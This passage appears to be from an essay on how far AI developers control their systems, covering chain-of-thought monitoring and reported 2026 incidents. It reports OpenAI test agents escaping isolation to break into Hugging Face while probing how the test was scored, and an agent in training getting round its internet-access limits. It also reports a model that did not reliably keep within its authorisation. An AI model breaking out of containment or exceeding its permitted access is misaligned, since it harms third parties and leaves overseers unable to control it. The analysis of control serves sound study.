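Another advantage of inside access has weakened. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and their makers read it or have another model read it. Belrose's reply to Byrnes listed forcing an AI to explain itself in human language as one way people can control its thinking. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its newest model had become harder to monitor. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a problem with its own product, so the statement is credible. It doesn't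 mean that monitoring had become useless, and the company still had the weights, though weights are far harder to interpret than sentences.

Neither finding shows that makers must lose inside access as systems become more capable. A company could, for instance, refuse to build models whose reasoning it can't follow, though it might fall behind a competitor that builds them.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

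From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated independently and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

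OpenAI wanted the agents to do their exercises inside the test environment, but it failed to keep them there. The agents don't seem to have set out to defy the company, but they looked for ways past its barriers, as an opponent would, and the barriers had to withstand that. OpenAI could change what the agents were doing once it knew about it, but it found out a week after the attack had ended. By the four tests, it did not control their conduct during the attack.

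OpenAI had inside access the whole time. It owned the agents and could have stopped them at any moment but, like Wiener's operator with a working off switch, didn't know that it should. The access was much more useful afterwards, when investigators could go through the agents' messages and reasoning more thoroughly than any detective could examine 700 human burglars.

OpenAI had more control over its training, at least over whether it took place. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round the limits on its internet access, according to an OpenAI report described by the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, and within days it said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use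 that involved tools. It was able to stop training, hold to that decision while competitors carried on, and start again later. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents tried to keep a run going, so nobody knows whether OpenAI could have stopped them if they had.

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI could pause training for as long as it liked, but it could not yet produce a model that dependably kept to its instructions. It could influence the model's character, but it had less control over it than Belyaev had over the tameness of his foxes.

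The company did best at controlling which models the public could use. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra despite the commercial pressure to sell it, and in November released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This control would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents attacked during a test, before any question of release arose. It also depends on OpenAI keeping the weights on machines it controls. That lets the company withdraw GPT-6.2 Astra if it turns out badly, whereas a developer that publishes its weights can't recall the copies other people have made.
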